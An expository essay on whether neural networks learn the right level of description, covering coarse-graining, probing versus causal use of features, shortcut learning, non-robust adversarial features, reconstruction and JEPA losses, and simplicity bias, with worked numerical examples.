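# Whether neural networks learn the right level of description

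## What a level of description is

A level of description is a choice of variables for describing a system, anywhere from fine detail to broad summary. For example, a cat in a photograph can be described by its fur, including the colours and the way the hairs lie, or by its outline, with pointed ears and a long tail. Both descriptions are true, and either may be enough to tell the cats from the dogs in a given collection of photographs. An artificial neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, receives only the pixels and the correct answers, with no instruction to use the fur or the outline. The question is whether networks trained this way learn the right level, and how anyone could tell.

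### Coarse-graining

Physicists summarize a detailed description by coarse-graining it, which means applying a many-to-one map from detailed states (micro-states) to fewer summary states (macro-states). Quantities in the detailed description are called micro-variables, and quantities in the summary are called macro-variables. Temperature is the standard example, which *What is emergence, after all?* (Rizi, 2025) describes in these terms. The micro-state of a gas lists the velocity of every particle, and the map averages the particles' kinetic energies into one number. A vast number of different lists give the same average, so nobody can work out the velocities from the temperature.

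Any many-to-one map is a coarse-graining, even a useless one. For example, sorting the states of a gas by whether the left half of the container holds an odd number of particles would predict nothing of interest. In a good map, the present macro-state alone determines the next one, or its probabilities if chance is involved.

The technical name for the condition is strong lumpability. Chakraborty (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, states it for a system that jumps at random between micro-states, with probabilities that depend only on its current micro-state. Each macro-state is a block of micro-states. The grouping is strongly lumpable if, for every pair of blocks A and B, the total probability of jumping into B is the same from every micro-state in A. By a theorem of Kemeny and Snell, the macro-states then form a self-contained random process however the system starts out.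 If the condition fails, there are starting conditions for which knowing the earlier macro-states as well as the present one improves the forecast.

A game with a hundred coins meets the condition exactly. Lay out the coins, some showing heads and some tails. At each step, for every coin, draw one of the hundred at random (the coin itself included) and give the coin the face that the drawn one showed before the step. The micro-state is the full list of faces, and there are 2^100 such lists, about 10^30. Now suppose that k coins show heads. Each coin has a probability of k/100 of showing heads next, and the draws are independent, so the chance that the next number of heads is j follows the binomial formula:

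P(j | k) = C(100, j) × (k/100)^j × (1 − k/100)^(100 − j)

Here C(100, j) is the number of ways to choose j coins out of a hundred. The right-hand side does not depend on which coins show heads. If there are 30 heads now, the next number will be 30 on average, give or take about 4.6, whether the thirty lie side by side or scattered. Since k runs from 0 to 100, there are only 101 macro-states, compared with 2^100 micro-states. Recording the count takes seven binary digits instead of the hundred needed to record every face. The number of heads is an emergent variable, meaning a macro-variable that we can still use to predict the system's behaviour after discarding the detail.

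A count of 50 covers about 10^29 different arrangements, so one cannot infer from it whether the coin in the corner shows heads. But that information has no bearing on how the count will change. Chakraborty makes the same point with an older model, the Ehrenfest urn, in which one randomly chosen ball at a time moves between two urns. As the number of balls grows, the fraction of the micro-state's information contained in the count of balls in one urn approaches zero, but that count is still all one needs to predict the next count.

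The count of heads stops being a good summary if the rules of the coin game change slightly, so that the coins sit in a ring and each one copies its left or right neighbour with equal probability. If heads and tails alternate around the ring, both neighbours of every coin show the opposite face, so every coin turns over and the next count is exactly 50. If the 50 heads form one block instead, only the four coins at the two borders might turn over, and the next count can be anything from 48 to 52. The current count is 50 in both cases, but the odds for the next count differ. We therefore can't judge a summary without knowing how the system behaves.

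Banisch and Lima (2012), in *Markov Chain Aggregation for Simple Agent-Based Models on Symmetric Networks*, study this failure in the voter model, a close relative of the coin game in which one agent at a time adopts another's opinion. Counting opinions gives an exact macro-description only if every pair of agents is equally likely to interact. In their smallest counterexample, the middle one of three agents meets both of the others, who never meet each other. An agent who disagrees with the other two is twice as likely to switch opinion at the next step if it is in the middle. Recording whether the disagreeing agent is in the middle fixes the problem, and gives six macro-states instead of four, compared with eight micro-states.

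The general aim is to find the coarsest summary that loses no predictive power. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) build a theory of emergence on this idea in *Software in the natural world*, and compare such levels to software. When a computer executes c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, and the spins of the electrons in the transistors make no difference. In their theory, a level is closed with respect to prediction if finer detail would not improve the forecast, and closed with respect to causes if setting some macro-variables guarantees the outcome for others.

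Most real systems satisfy the condition only approximately. Rizi gives the relative fluctuation of temperature as roughly one over the square root of the number of particles, which is ten per cent for a hundred particles and about one part in a hundred billion for 10^22. How closely systems satisfy the condition varies, which is one reason researchers have proposed numerical scores, such as effective information, for comparing levels.

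### Two questions about a network

Asking whether a network works at the right level can mean asking which level of the world it has captured or which level best describes the network itself. In the coin example, the first depends on whether the model's predictions follow the number of heads or something else about the faces. The second arises because a network is also a system with a very large number of micro-states, which can be described at levels ranging from its individual units to a few summary variables.

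These questions can have different answers. Suppose a network modeling the ring of coins adds up the heads and applies the binomial formula. The number of heads accounts for everything the network does, so the network has a very good high-level description. But it is a wrong model of the ring, because the arrangement of the coins matters there. Now suppose a network modeling the original game always gives the correct odds, but assembles them from thousands of overlapping special cases, and no part of it tracks the number of heads. This network has captured the right level of description of the world, but an engineer who wants to know how it computes its answers may find no account much shorter than a list of its parts.

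The second network's outputs depend only on the count, so there is a short description of what it computes, but that description does not cover how it computes it. The neuroscientist David Marr similarly distinguished between the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows and the physical means that carry out the procedure. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) applies this distinction to networks and argues that explaining a network's behaviour as an approximation to a symbolic system can be illuminating even if its procedure involves no symbols. The best level for describing a model therefore depends partly on which of its properties one is trying to explain.

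Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish the model from the world because a network may reach its predictions by a route unlike the process that generated its training data. A mechanism found inside the network is therefore at most a hypothesis about the world, and testing it takes evidence from outside the network. They also treat the level at which one describes the network as a hypothesis. They give an example from the prefrontal cortex in which looking only at single neurons would have missed information present in the population. Researchers could still read the variables of a task from the population's activity after leaving out the neurons that individually responded to those variables.

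### Features that a network encodes and features that it uses

Training adjusts a network's parameters, its internal numbers, to lower its loss over the training examples. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers. An ordinary loss for classifying pictures depends only on the outputs, so two networks that give identical outputs on every training photograph have identical losses, even if one relies on fur and the other on outline.

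Fur and outline are both features, which are properties of the input that a network represents or responds to. A representation is a pattern of activity inside the network that carries information about such a property. The choice between features begins to matter under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later given. The later data might include line drawings of cats, which have no fur, or close-ups of a cat's flank, which show no outline.

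To find out which features a network represents, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a feature from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the feature is encoded. The network uses a feature only if changing it inside the network changes the output, and many encoded features fail that test. For instance, the pixels of a cat photograph contain the colour of the cat's eyes. Unless some layer discards that information, a probe may find it many layers later, even if the network's answer never depends on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internal workings, adds that a probe may be detecting something correlated with its target, such as how common a word is instead of its part of speech.

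Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, demonstrated the gap in a vision transformer that they trained to count up to ten black squares and rectangles. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps a vector of numbers (a token) for each patch at every layer. An additional token gathers evidence from the whole image and supplies the answer. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from a single object's token with more than 90% accuracy. Huang and Chang then ran the network on pairs of images with different counts and copied an object's token from one run into the other (an interchange intervention, or activation patching). In the final layers, this did not change the answer, so the network was not using the count encoded in those tokens.

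The middle layers showed the reverse. The probe recovered the count poorly from object tokens, yet copying the token of an object present in both images could switch the answer from one to two. A weak probe result therefore does not prove that a token has no effect on the answer. The evidence comes from a single network, artificial images and 20 image pairs. The result for the final layers is also partly due to the design, because the answer comes from the additional token, and by then an object's token has few layers left in which to influence the answer. The distinction does not depend on this experiment. Hu and colleagues point to a parallel in human vision, where researchers can read an object's category from many regions of the visual system, but only some of those regions predict how people categorise it.

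### Two senses of emergence

The word "emergence" has a fairly exact meaning in the study of complex systems. According to Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, it requires at least that a system become organised in such a way that a new and usually shorter description can predict it without the microscopic detail. Their example is a fluid. Molecular dynamics tracks the position and momentum of every molecule, while fluid dynamics uses only bulk quantities such as pressure.

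In writing about language models (networks trained to predict the next word of a text), the same term commonly means a sudden jump in ability as models grow. Krakauer and colleagues cite a test of three-digit addition in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. These scores are not evidence of whether any of the models acquired a shorter description, which can happen without a jump. In *Emergence*, a review that ranges from physics to sociology, McKenzie (2025) defines an emergent property as one that the whole has and the parts lack. McKenzie finds that nobody has established discontinuity as either necessary or sufficient for emergence.

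Some jumps come from the scoring. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple example in which an underlying score rises smoothly with the logarithm of model size, but the benchmark records only whether the score has passed a threshold, so the reported result jumps from 0 to 1. Marking sums as either wholly right or wrong has a similar effect. If a model gets each of four digits right half the time, independently, it gets about 6% of the sums right; at 95% per digit, it gets about 81%.

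Thresholds alone do not explain every jump in performance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared addition models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. Their scores fell into two separate clusters even on a continuous measure. But even a real jump does not show what has changed inside the network. Krakauer and colleagues, who were sceptical about language models, would reserve the word "emergence" for good performance that comes with new coarse-grained internal representations.

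### Four meanings of "right"

A level of description can be right because it is sufficient for the task. Fur is sufficient for recognising cats if every photograph in the collection shows it clearly, and accuracy on new photographs from the same source measures this sufficiency. A level can also be right because it is stable under change. Accuracy after a distribution shift, for example on drawings or hairless breeds, measures this stability. A network that does very well on the first test can still do badly on the second.

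The "right" level may also mean the level that humans use. Researchers test this in image classifiers with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, and compare the network's choices with people's. Agreement makes a network easier to understand and its mistakes easier to foresee, but it does not guarantee accuracy, since people may overlook reliable, useful detail.

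Finally, a level can be causally correct, meaning that changing one of its variables has the consequences the description predicts. The number of heads in the original coin game meets this test, because turning over a tail raises every coin's chance of showing heads at the next step by one hundredth, whichever tail it is. A description can predict well without being causally correct. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, mention that the students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades. Hours of work may predict grades quite well, but ordering a struggling student to work less would not help, because aptitude affects both.

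More than one level of description may be causally correct. Lange and Kording describe a broken vase in two ways, first as stress and cracks spreading through a network of molecules, then as a cat knocking the vase off a shelf. Both accounts identify real causes, but a glassmaker needs the first, and the vase's owner can do more with the second. Lange and Kording argue that for agents acting in the everyday world, a causal model should be good enough for the purpose at hand, which means trading detail against simplicity and ease of learning.

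## How a training loss picks the scale of what is learned

The owner of a broken vase and a glassmaker can each choose the description that suits their purpose, but a network in training is guided only by its loss. If relying on fur and relying on outline produce the same outputs for every training image, the loss is the same for both. Outline may keep working on different photographs where fur fails, but the loss does not reflect this difference because it is computed only on the training images.

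When two descriptions predict the training answers equally well, the one the network learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning the kinds of function it tends towards when the data leave several possible. This bias comes from the architecture and the training procedure, among other things. But exact ties are rare. Usually one description predicts the training answers a little better, and training pushes the network towards it whether or not it is the one that will continue to hold.

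### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but fails when conditions change. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many seemingly unrelated failures of neural networks come from shortcuts, and illustrated the idea with pictures of stars and moons. In every training picture, stars appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Moons were also smaller. A network could therefore sort the pictures by shape, by the number of white pixels or by position, and any of these rules would score well on new pictures of the same kind. The small network that Geirhos and colleagues trained used position. When they put the stars and moons elsewhere, its accuracy fell to chance.

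Engineers usually test a network on images held back from training, but those images come from the same source as the training images and contain the same shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia well in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could then predict pneumonia reasonably well from how common it was there.

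The architecture can sometimes rule out a shortcut, but someone has to know which feature is the wrong one to use. A convolutional network applies the same small detectors at every position in an image, so its design would have prevented it from sorting stars and moons by position, according to Geirhos and colleagues.

### A worked example with two cues

A small example shows how strongly the loss can favour a feature that will not stay predictive. Suppose half the photographs show cats and half show dogs, and each contains two cues, texture and shape, that each indicate either cat or dog. Texture indicates the correct label in 98% of training images and shape in 95%. Given the label, the two cues are right or wrong independently of each other.

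The usual loss for a classifier is the cross-entropy. For each image, take minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer, then average over the images. The unit is the nat. A network that always gives each label a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. If a network reads only texture, it does best by giving 98% to whichever label the texture suggests, and its loss is

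−0.98 ln 0.98 − 0.02 ln 0.02 ≈ 0.098 nats.

The same sum for shape alone, with 0.95 and 0.05, comes to about 0.199 nats.

A network that combines the cues can do better than either. By Bayes's rule, independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds. Texture multiplies them by 98/2 = 49 and shape by 95/5 = 19, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds of cat = t × ln 49 + s × ln 19

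Here t is +1 if the texture points to cat and −1 if it points to dog, and s does the same for shape. The weights are about 3.89 and 2.94. Whenever the cues disagree, texture wins by odds of 49 to 19, so the classifier gives the label that texture suggests a probability of about 72%. There are four possible cases:

| Cues that point to the correct label | Share of training images | Share once texture is uninformative | Probability given to the correct label |
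|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 93.1% | 47.5% | 99.9% |
| Texture only | 4.9% | 2.5% | 72.1% |
| Shape only | 1.9% | 47.5% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 0.1% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

On the training images, the combined classifier has a loss of about 0.048 nats, half that of texture alone. Both have an accuracy of 98%, because adding shape changes the classifier's confidence but never its top answer. A researcher who altered the shape information inside the combined classifier would see its probabilities change, and could correctly report that it uses shape.

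Now suppose that texture points to the correct label only half the time, while shape is as reliable as before. The classifier still follows texture in every image, so its accuracy falls to 50%. Its loss rises to about 0.785 nats, which is worse than always giving each label a probability of one half. A classifier that used only shape would still be right 95% of the time. Cue-conflict images put real networks in a similar position.

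The loss favours whichever cue is more reliable in the training data, whether that cue is fine or coarse. If texture had indicated the correct label in 94% of the training images, the best classifier would have followed shape and kept its 95% accuracy after the change. Real networks also tend to learn simple features first, and this can affect which cue they use.

### Fine detail that people cannot see

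An experiment by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) is strong evidence that networks do not pick up fine detail only by accidentally fitting noise in a limited set of examples. It concerned adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. Many researchers had treated these as flaws in the networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* proposed instead that the small changes alter patterns that really predict the label.

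They defined a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each image, scaled to mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if the average of y × f is positive, where y is the image's label, written as +1 or −1. In the example above, that average is 0.96 for texture and 0.90 for shape. A useful feature is robust if the average stays positive even after an adversary makes the worst possible small change to every image, and non-robust if it does not. The standard training loss does not distinguish between the two kinds.

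Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features were enough for a network to learn from. They took images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and picked a new class at random for each image. They made a tiny change to each image that led an ordinary network to assign it to the new class, then relabelled it to match. The collection looked mislabelled to a person, since a photograph of a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these images got 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled photographs right, compared with 95.3% for a network with normal training and 10% for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the same method gave 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

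With random relabelling, the tiny changes can also add a little visible evidence for the new class. A second version of the experiment avoided this problem by moving every image of a given class to the same new class. Anything visible that the network learned would then lead it to the wrong answer on ordinary photographs. The network still got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet.

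Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept mainly the features used by a network resistant to adversarial changes. Ordinary training on that set produced a fairly resistant network, so the vulnerability depends at least partly on the features in the training data.

The results do not explain every adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates those that exploit predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of trained weights. Non-robust features also need not be alien to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small parts of recognisable things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. The experiment still shows that fine detail can be sufficient for much of the task. But if the right level is one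 that is stable under change, fine detail is the wrong level by construction, since an imperceptible change can reverse it.

### Discarding detail before training

If networks rely on unwanted detail, an engineer could try to remove it from the data before training. In *Data coarse graining can improve model performance*, Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2025) worked out when this helps for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. They deleted features before fitting the weights, starting either with those most weakly related to the number being predicted or with those most strongly related to it, and compared the results.

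Their formula gives the error on new data in units of the noise variance. In one case, there are 900 features and 1,200 examples, the signal is four times as strong as the noise, and the true weights are spread evenly between −1 and 1. With every feature kept and no penalty on large weights, the error is 3.0. Deleting the weaker half of the features lowers it to 1.4, although this throws away an eighth of the signal. Deleting the stronger half raises it to 6.2. Deleting the weaker half helps because it leaves fewer weights to estimate. A weak feature contributes little information, and its badly estimated weight can add more error than the information removes. Nguyen and colleagues found that deleting weak features could still help when they set the penalty on large weights to its best value.

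Training on coarse-grained data can beat training on the full data, even though coarse-graining can only lose information. But this coarse-graining scheme ranks features by how well they predict the answer in the training data, so with the cats and dogs it would delete shape before texture. It reduces errors that come from having too few examples, but it doesn't protect against a distribution shift. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that discarding the background of a photograph might help with that, since an object's shape is usually a better guide to what it is. The person preparing the data then has to know which level of description will still predict the answer after the shift.

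### Losses that reward reconstruction

Many networks train without labels. In an autoencoder, for example, an encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers (the code), and a decoder rebuilds the image from the code. The usual loss is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. This loss also favours some features over others, but by a different criterion.

Suppose two unrelated numbers describe each photograph of a cat or dog. Overall brightness has a variance of 99, and a measure of ear shape, equal to +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, has a variance of 1. If an autoencoder's code has room for only one number, keeping brightness loses 1% of the variance and keeping ear shape loses 99%, so the code with the lowest squared error contains only brightness. A classifier that uses this code will be right half the time, although the discarded number identified every animal.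 A code with room for two numbers would have kept both. In general, if the encoder and decoder are linear, the k-number code with the lowest squared error keeps the k directions in which the data vary most, known as the principal components.

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, found a similar effect when they filtered the images of TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, before training a classifier on them. The classifier reached 45% accuracy when they kept only the high-variance directions that account for 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% when they kept only low-variance directions that account for 20%. In natural photographs, the high-variance directions are mostly broad patches of light and dark. A reconstruction loss can therefore select a level too coarse for recognising objects, whereas the classifiers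 in the Ilyas experiment had learned from detail too fine for people to see.

Networks with the same reconstruction error can also learn codes that contain very different information. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten classes of ImageNet photographs. In each pair, one network learned only to reconstruct the images, while the other also learned to classify them from its code. At the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. Their mathematical analysis suggests that the problem grows with complicated backgrounds, finer classes and higher resolution, and that a large enough code can hold the information needed for both tasks. Masking, which hides parts of the input and trains the network to fill them in, can help, depending on the dataset and the size of the hidden patches. They also proved that adding ordinary random noise to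 the input does not help in the linear case.

Reconstruction can also lead a network to learn the right level of description. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza (2026), in *Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace*, repeated the filtering test on six collections of handwriting in five languages and found the opposite pattern. Most of the variance in a line of handwriting comes from the contrast between ink and paper, which is also what a reader needs. A recogniser did nearly as well with only the high-variance directions as with the full images, while the low-variance directions were almost useless. They then compared six training methods using the same encoder and data. Five used no transcriptions, and the sixth used them to pair up lines. When the training data was real handwriting, a masked autoencoder that reconstructs pixels led to an average character error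 rate of 5.5%, compared with 10.6% for V-JEPA-2, the best method that did not reconstruct pixels.

Pixel reconstruction remains competitive for photographs too. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, trained a masked autoencoder called Pixio on two billion web images, with harder masking tasks and a stronger architecture than earlier masked autoencoders. At similar scale, it matched or outperformed DINOv3, a leading model trained without pixel reconstruction, on tasks such as estimating depth and outlining objects. The 2024 result is therefore best read as a warning about what squared error rewards, since larger codes and well-chosen masks can make up for much of the problem.

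### Predicting a representation instead of pixels

LeCun and others have argued that a network should predict its own representation of the missing part of an input, rather than the missing part itself. This design is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). V-JEPA, the version for video, hides part of a clip. An encoder turns the visible part into vectors, and a predictor uses them to estimate the vectors that a second encoder, which sees the full clip, produces for the hidden part. The loss is the average absolute difference between the estimated and actual vectors. Since the loss never compares pixels, the encoder can leave out whatever is hard to predict, such as the flutter of individual leaves.

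If V-JEPA's encoders gave every clip the same vectors, its predictions would be perfect, but the vectors would contain no information about the clips. V-JEPA counters this partly by making the target encoder a slow-moving average of the main one. A milder form of the problem can remain. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) points out that a narrow representation can be easy to predict, so a low loss does not guarantee that the representation contains the information a task requires.

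In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches mathematically, using linear networks. Joint-embedding methods train a network to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same image, for example with different lighting, and distinct representations to different images. In the analysis, these methods tolerate large irrelevant features better than reconstruction does, but reconstruction is preferable when those features are small. With either approach, even unlimited data will not make the network ignore irrelevant features unless the alterations vary them enough. The choice of alterations therefore helps determine which level of detail the network disregards.

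The best-known evidence for predicting representations is a test of intuitive physics. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) showed V-JEPA pairs of videos, one physically possible and the other impossible, for example because a ball rolled behind a screen and never came out. They used the model's prediction error to measure surprise and counted a pair as correct if the error was larger for the impossible video. V-JEPA got 98% of pairs right on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab, compared with 50% for guessing. VideoMAEv2, which learns by filling in missing pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks.

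Garrido and colleagues then varied the training to test what mattered. A version trained on only 128 hours of distinct video still scored above 70% on the properties they considered, and a small model with 115 million parameters scored above 85%. Hiding random pixels during training instead of large blocks lowered the IntPhys score by about five points. They concluded that predicting in an abstract representation was the key factor. But V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 also differ in their training data and exact tasks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of predicting representations instead of pixels. On GRASP, V-JEPA was not significantly better than untrained networks at detecting colour changes, objects passing through each other or wrong collision outcomes.

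Its successor, V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours of internet video. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), it reached 77.3% accuracy on Something-Something v2, a test of recognising movements. After training on a further 62 hours of robot video, it could plan how a robot arm should grasp and move objects in new settings (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025). *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) added spatial detail by applying the loss to visible patches as well as hidden ones, and at several depths of the encoder. Robot grasping succeeded 20 percentage points more often than with the earlier model, while the score for recognising movements barely changed, at 77.7%. The model and the dataset were also larger, so the new loss may not account for the whole gain. But a bigger improvement in grasping than in recognition is what one would expect if grasping a cup takes a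 finer description than recognising that someone has picked it up.

Later tests cast doubt on treating prediction error as evidence that a model understands physics. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, made videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a hole. In each setting, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Stopping is physically possible only with the platform, and falling through only with the hole. V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error for stopping in both settings, so its error depended on the type of motion rather than on whether the motion was possible. A single error threshold for separating possible from impossible events was 80.7% accurate with the hole and 27.1% accurate with the platform.

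Hristov and colleagues also trained probes for IntPhys 2, a harder benchmark. A probe of V-JEPA 2's activity could distinguish possible from impossible events 57.9% of the time, compared with 49.2% for a model trained on pixels, so V-JEPA 2 encodes a little more of the physics. It also retained information about appearance. Changing a video's hue moved V-JEPA 2's representation by 57% of the typical distance between unrelated videos at the first layer and only 8% at the last, but a probe was still 97.7% accurate at identifying which of four versions of a video's appearance the model had received.

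Where the error arises also matters, because a model can score well on a whole video through differences unrelated to the broken law. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) compared the error averaged over a whole video with the error at the time and place of the violation. For a small V-JEPA model early in its training on videos from children's head cameras, the two measures gave different results on 28.7% of pairs. In 19 of 150 pairs, the model passed the whole-video test even though its error at the violation was lower for the impossible video than for the possible one. By the end of training, the measures agreed on about 89% of pairs.

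Predicting representations changes which details the loss rewards, and on some tests it gives clearly better results. But the loss still rewards whatever makes the hidden part of a clip predictable. In ordinary video, an object's typical motion may predict the hidden part nearly as well as the rule that solid things do not pass through each other.

### Varied tasks and limited capacity

The problem plausibly shrinks as training becomes broader. A description that works for one task may fail on others, so each additional task rules out some descriptions. A network with limited capacity also cannot store a separate trick for every task, so it must find features that serve many at once. A network trained on enough varied tasks would then have few workable descriptions left, and those would probably reflect how the world is organised. For similar reasons, some researchers expect different large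 models to come to represent the world in the same way.

We can test both halves of this argument with the two-cue example. Suppose that one training image in ten is now a drawing, in which texture points to the correct label only half the time. Texture is then right in 93.2% of all images, compared with 95% for shape. If the network cannot tell drawings from photographs, the best classifier now follows shape whenever the cues disagree, and its accuracy stays at 95% even if texture later becomes useless everywhere. A modest amount of variety can be enough to cause this switch, which happens once drawings make up more than one-sixteenth of the collection.

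Adding variety does not have this effect if texture remains just as predictive. A million more photographs of cats and dogs, with texture still right 98% of the time, would leave the weights unchanged. Geirhos and colleagues observed that even very large and varied datasets usually contain many shortcuts, because many shortcuts reflect real regularities. For example, cows mostly stand on grass, so most new photographs of cows will also show grass.

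Limited capacity alone does not make a network learn shape instead of texture. A network with room for one cue and a single task would learn texture, because its loss of 0.098 nats is lower than the 0.199 for shape. If the network instead had ten two-way tasks, shape might be 95% reliable in all of them, and texture 98% reliable in eight but useless in the other two. Texture alone would then give an average loss of about 0.217 nats, so the network would do better with shape, at 0.199. Shape gives the lower loss once texture is useless in more than about one task in six. A network with room for both cues, however, can still use texture for the eight tasks where it is more reliable than shape.

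The same escape is available with the drawings, because most networks could easily tell a drawing from a photograph, then use texture for photographs and shape for drawings. That conditional rule has a loss of about 0.063 nats on the mixed collection, compared with 0.098 for the best classifier that treats all the images alike. Given enough capacity, the loss therefore favours the conditional rule, and accuracy on photographs would again fall to 50% if their texture stopped being informative. Variety removes a shortcut only if the training data include cases where the shortcut fails and the network cannot treat those cases as exceptions.

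## Which features a network learns first

The cat-and-dog calculation assumed that training finds the classifier with the lowest possible loss. Real training starts from small random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, usually by gradient descent. Each step moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, in proportion to how steeply the loss falls. Some features grow much faster than others under this rule, so a network can reach a low loss with those features before it uses the rest. Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn simple features first, and sometimes to learn only those.

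### Strong features grow first

The mechanism is easiest to see in a linear network with one hidden layer, whose outputs are weighted sums of its inputs. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the learning equations for this case in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. They assumed uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and divided the task into modes. A mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the correct outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two vary together.

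The network's own version of a mode is a product u = a × b, where a is the weight into the hidden layer and b is the weight out of it. If a and b start out equal, gradient descent on the squared error gives

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ sets the time scale. The factor s − u is the error that remains, and it shrinks as the network learns. The factor u makes growth slow at first, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight and both are small. The mode therefore stays near zero for a while, rises quickly and levels off at s. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/s.

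Suppose two modes have strengths 4 and 1 and start at u = 0.001. The stronger mode reaches half its final value at about 1.04τ. The weaker one is then at 0.8% of its final value and doesn't get halfway until 3.45τ. Without a hidden layer, both modes would get halfway at the same time, so the order in this example comes entirely from multiplying two small weights.

The modes in this solution do not interact. The network eventually learns all of them if it has enough hidden units, and otherwise learns only the strongest ones. When two features predict the same label, however, learning one removes part of the error that would have made the other grow. In the cats and dogs example, shape has a correlation of 0.90 with the label. Once a network trained on squared error has learned texture, the covariance between shape and the remaining error is only about 0.07, so shape grows about thirteen times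 more slowly than it would have at the start.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" to describe how frequent features slowed the learning of rarer ones. Under the cross-entropy loss, the error signal from an image is one minus the probability the network gives the correct label. This signal falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.001 once that probability reaches 99.9%, whichever feature the network uses.

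*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes an example in which a network with 500 hidden units learns to separate two classes of points in a plane. In one arrangement of the points, the network used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that the horizontal coordinate alone could separate the classes, a network trained on them used only that coordinate. Longer training, a different architecture and several standard methods for reducing overfitting did not change this.

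### Complex features that networks never learn

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested how extreme the bias can be in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces needed in a boundary that separates the classes as well as that feature allows. A linear feature needs one piece, since one class has low values and the other high. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate in five bands, so the boundary needs four pieces. One of their datasets had a linear feature and 49 five-slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly.

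Shah and colleagues tested which features a trained network used by shuffling the values of some features between examples, which broke their connection with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the slab features did not change its accuracy and barely changed its confidence. The result was the same with 249 complex features and one simple one. Networks easily learned the slab features when the linear one was missing.

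Another version of the test used images with a handwritten digit stacked above a small photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image classifiers relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

In another experiment, the linear feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while the complex features, now with seven bands, still predicted it perfectly. The networks again used only the linear feature and were about 95% accurate on new examples. The complex features would have given a lower loss, but gradient descent did not find them. Accuracy on the training examples was above 98%, which suggests that the networks memorised many of the exceptions. Neither averaging several networks nor training on adversarial examples solved the problem.

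These datasets are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) noted in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic data because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Outside such datasets, it is hard to say how often a network completely ignores a useful complex feature.

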